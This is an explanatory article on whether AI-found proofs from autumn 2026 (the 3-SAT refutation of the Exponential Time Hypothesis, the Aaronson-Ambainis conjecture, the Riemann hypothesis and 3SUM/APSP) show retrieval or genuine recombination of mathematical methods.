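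The retrieval explanation covers three claims of very different strength. A model might recall whole answers, recombine known methods, or recombine them only when somebody has given it the right ones. The proofs of autumn 2026 are relevant to all three.

### An algorithm nobody can use

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "A or not B or C", each with three parts, and all the clauses must be true at once. With n variables, the formula has 2^n possible true-or-false assignments. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero.

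OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog that Gasarch shares with Lance Fortnow, the algorithm's running time is governed by

2^(O(n × log log n / √log n)),

where the O allows for a constant multiplier. The fraction beside n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can survive. It shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant left out, it is 1 for 2^16 variables, a half for 2^256 and a sixteenth for 2^65,536.

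In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version with this bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could hold such an input, so nobody could have discovered the algorithm's advantage by running programs and timing them. Szeider also checked that the statement OpenAI had verified in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, correctly expresses the claimed result with a slightly weaker bound.

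Anthropic published its own refutation the next day, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The paper's provenance note attributes the core algorithm to an internal Claude model, which found it on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The model found the algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so it couldn't have copied the published result. Somebody presumably chose the problem, but that is a small contribution because the whole field knew about the question.

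The paper also cites 92 works, including a 2024 proof by Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski that two conjectures about the difficulty of computation, the asymptotic rank conjecture and the set cover conjecture, cannot both be true. Specialists therefore already had reason to suspect that some of their beliefs about hard problems were wrong. The model started from a literature full of partial results, as a human researcher would.

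### What was new in the Aaronson-Ambainis proof

For the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, experts have written an explanation that allows a closer comparison with earlier work. The conjecture concerns algorithms that learn about a long string of bits by looking up one bit at a time, and whether a quantum computer could need far fewer lookups.

The connection to ordinary algebra dates from 1998. If a quantum algorithm makes T lookups, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits with degree at most 2T, meaning that no term multiplies more than 2T bits together. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that any such polynomial of low degree, unless it is nearly constant, has at least one bit with substantial influence, meaning that flipping it tends to change the result noticeably.

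According to the conjecture, a polynomial can't have a low degree, vary substantially and depend only slightly on each bit all at once. Some examples show why this is plausible. The polynomial x₁ has degree 1, but its value depends entirely on one bit. The average of 1,000 bits also has degree 1 and depends only slightly on each bit, but it hardly varies. For random bits, it is within about 0.03 of a half 95 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the 1,000 bits does vary and depends only slightly on each bit, but its polynomial has a very high degree.

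If that is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum algorithm on most inputs:

1. Find a bit with substantial influence and look it up.
2. Put its value into the polynomial, which leaves a simpler polynomial.
3. Repeat until the polynomial is nearly constant, then read off the answer.

Aaronson and Ambainis had worked all of this out in 2009, but nobody had proved that the influential bit always exists. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls a failed attempt in 2019 and many proofs of special cases, some of them very recent. The AI proof shows that for a polynomial of degree d, some bit always has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶, which is one in a million when d is 10.

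In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) break the argument into four main steps and relate each to earlier research. The proof connects influence with certificates, which are sets of bits that determine a function's value, and they compare this connection with a conjecture by Lovett and Zhang. They relate the next step to the Poincaré inequality, a classical bound on how much a function varies, and to work on the chance that two events happen for separate reasons. The deepest step, which they call the antipodal routing lemma, relies on comparing the determinants of two matrices and resembles a lemma by David Reimer.

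Most of the neighbouring results were already known. The new contribution appears to be a chain of inequalities that nobody had stated in this form, and the discovery that they lead to the conjecture. A system that retrieved the closest stored proof would have returned a special case or the failed attempt.

The human contribution is harder to determine. David Turturean found the proof using the startup Physical Superintelligence's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model. Aaronson doesn't know what that system added to the model. If people built useful strategies into the system, they deserve some of the credit for the search. Blanc and colleagues then had to understand the proof before they could explain it, and they used Anthropic's public models to help.

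### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. He found it "working with Claude", according to a statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). Independent groups confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

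Alpöge contributed much more to the proof than any person did to Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with an easier version of the question and steered the work towards an area where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude supplied an essential idea near the end. The proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what the model could have done alone.

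Nobody can yet say how original the proof's ideas are. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they are fairly sure that a proof requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If he was right, the proof contains such an idea, but Williams notes that mathematicians will need months to look for it.

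### Recalling a whole answer

A model can't have recalled a proof that didn't exist. Specialists had spent years looking for solutions to the 3-SAT problem and the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, and would have recognised a published one. It is therefore much safer to rule out retrieval in these cases than for an obscure Erdős problem that one person had marked as open.

Retrieval is a little harder to rule out for the Riemann hypothesis. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking that draft. A private draft is unlikely to have reached a model's training data, and nothing in these accounts connects the two proofs, but a careful tester would compare them once both can be read.

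Several of the results also contradict the earlier literature. Most specialists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that many were also sure computers could multiply two n × n matrices in roughly n² steps. OpenAI's models proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. A system that repeated the most common opinion in its training data would have answered both questions wrongly.

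If a model proposed stored fragments more or less blindly, a checker would be very unlikely to find a proof among them. The 14 million tokens behind the 3-SAT algorithm would allow only 14,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each, and choosing one of those attempts supplies about 14 bits of information. Even if the writer faces a real choice between two options only once every ten tokens, a 1,000-token argument requires 100 bits. The model had to supply the other 86 by favouring the right options. A checker that approved each step separately could contribute more, but then the model would be working through the problem step by step, which the blind-search explanation denies.

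### Recombining known methods

The claim that models recombine known methods fits the evidence much better. The disproof of Erdős's distance conjecture used known mathematics, and each step of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof resembles earlier work. Simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) also appeared quickly. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) discussed another a month later. This suggests that the necessary ideas were within reach, although a simpler proof is easier to find once someone has shown that the result is true.

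The Unique Games Conjecture may be an exception. It says that for a large family of optimisation problems, even good approximate solutions are hard to compute. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October, and Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, began reading it that night. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her messages. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction and unlike the codes that specialists had used. She also complained that it named earlier papers without explaining why they applied. This was one expert's first impression, and she might later recognise parts of the construction, but she was well placed to notice anything familiar.

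Whether recombination explains everything depends on the size of the pieces. Every proof in Lean combines a few basic rules, so if those rules are the pieces, all mathematics is recombination and the claim can't be false. The claim can be tested if the pieces are whole theorems, and the new code is evidence against that version.

Recombination also differs from retrieval. The search program for the 24 Game only combines four given numbers using known operations, but it still computes its answers. A model that combines a 1982 technique with a 2019 conjecture to get a theorem does the same kind of thing, with far more possible combinations.

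### How near the methods had to be

An experiment in October and November 2026 tested how much help public models need to find a proof concerning two famous problems, 3SUM and APSP. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero, and the obvious good methods take about n² steps. APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the obvious good methods take about n³ steps. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a note from about two years earlier, when specialists widely believed that nobody could reduce either exponent. An internal Anthropic model then found a way to reduce both.

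By 2023, two researchers had come very close to the solution. They had devised the same general approach as the model, tried it on several tensors (the objects from which fast methods of matrix multiplication are built), failed, and put their notes aside. The tensor that works comes from a 1982 paper. After seeing the model's proof, one of the two gave Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 the old notes, the 1982 paper and a 2019 paper with some related conjectures, and told them not to use the internet. Fable refuted the conjectures in 20 minutes and Opus in 27. After a second prompt, each model reached a result that, by known arguments, gives faster methods for both famous problems.

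Without the notes, neither model succeeded in three attempts, although the prompt still pointed to the right 1982 paper. In one attempt, Fable wrote that it didn't believe a refutation existed along that route.

| What the models received | Attempts | Refuted the 2019 conjectures |
|---|---|---|
| Both papers and the unpublished notes | 2 | 2 |
| Both papers only | 6 | 0 |

If the notes had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 28 chance of both successes falling in the top row. But six failures are compatible with a success rate of almost 40 per cent per attempt, and the experimenter had a stake in the result, wanting to show how much the field's earlier work had contributed. The experiment is decent evidence that these public models needed to be given the approach.

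The internal model didn't need the notes, which had never been shared, though its training data did contain the published papers around them. How far a model can go beyond known methods to reach a new result therefore seems to depend on the model, and the 2026 results suggest that this distance is growing. That is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what recombination can reach.

The companies' successes still overstate how far their systems can go beyond existing methods. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI's October release solved 372 major open problems, less than a tenth of those the AI had received. It must therefore have failed on more than 3,300. If experts could compare the two groups, they would learn more about how much the AI needs nearby methods than they can from the successes alone. The retrieval view would gain support if the solved problems had a lot of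 closely related work in the literature and the unsolved ones had little.

### Reused ideas in ordinary research

Models have shown less originality in ordinary research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

This fits the retrieval view's prediction that models will be less original where nothing can check their proposals. A proof checker rejects every bad argument, but nobody has a tool that reliably checks whether a research question is interesting.

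But the study doesn't show that the models were retrieving answers. A model that applies an old idea to new data still has to do the calculations and write the report. Relying on a first attempt may also reflect effort or training, and one attempt doesn't show what a model could find in 14 million tokens. The systems differed too, since the 3-SAT and Aaronson-Ambainis proofs came from models that the public couldn't use. The fairest reading is that originality in mathematics has not carried over to work that is harder to check as fully as the proofs alone might suggest.

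Solving open problems shows that the models have great skill in mathematics, but we can infer little from it about how efficiently they acquired that skill, which is what Chollet measures. By his measure, a system can prove a great theorem and still be a slow learner. A mathematician reads a few thousand papers in a lifetime, whereas the models trained on far more text than that and then wrote 14 million tokens on one problem, about as many words as a hundred books.

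### Would mathematicians pass?

If reusing known methods counts as retrieval, most mathematicians retrieve most of the time. Gasarch guesses that 99 per cent of all theorems use mathematics that is already known, and finds it odd to hold this against AI. Few mathematicians would deny that their ordinary work is problem-solving. The two researchers who had the right approach to 3SUM in 2023 were also planning to combine it with an existing tensor, but had not tried the one that worked.

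People still differ from the models in two relevant ways. They usually know which paper an idea came from, while a model may use an unpublished remark or a half-remembered lemma without being able to say so. People also decide which problems deserve attention. Aaronson and Ambainis posed their conjecture and explained why it mattered, and the AI system answered a question that people had already made precise. None of these proofs can show whether a model is capable of posing a good problem, which is also a kind of novelty.

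Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture with a few more years of work. If so, the AI did what human experts could have done with known methods and patience, which places it level with them. To compare the two fairly, experts would have to judge the originality of AI and human proofs of similar problems without knowing which was which.

The usual candidate for a problem that demands more than this is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that he still believes it requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He also admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and didn't imagine that within five years it would find the proofs itself. A month later, in *Uneasy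 Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, he stood by his old prediction that "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".
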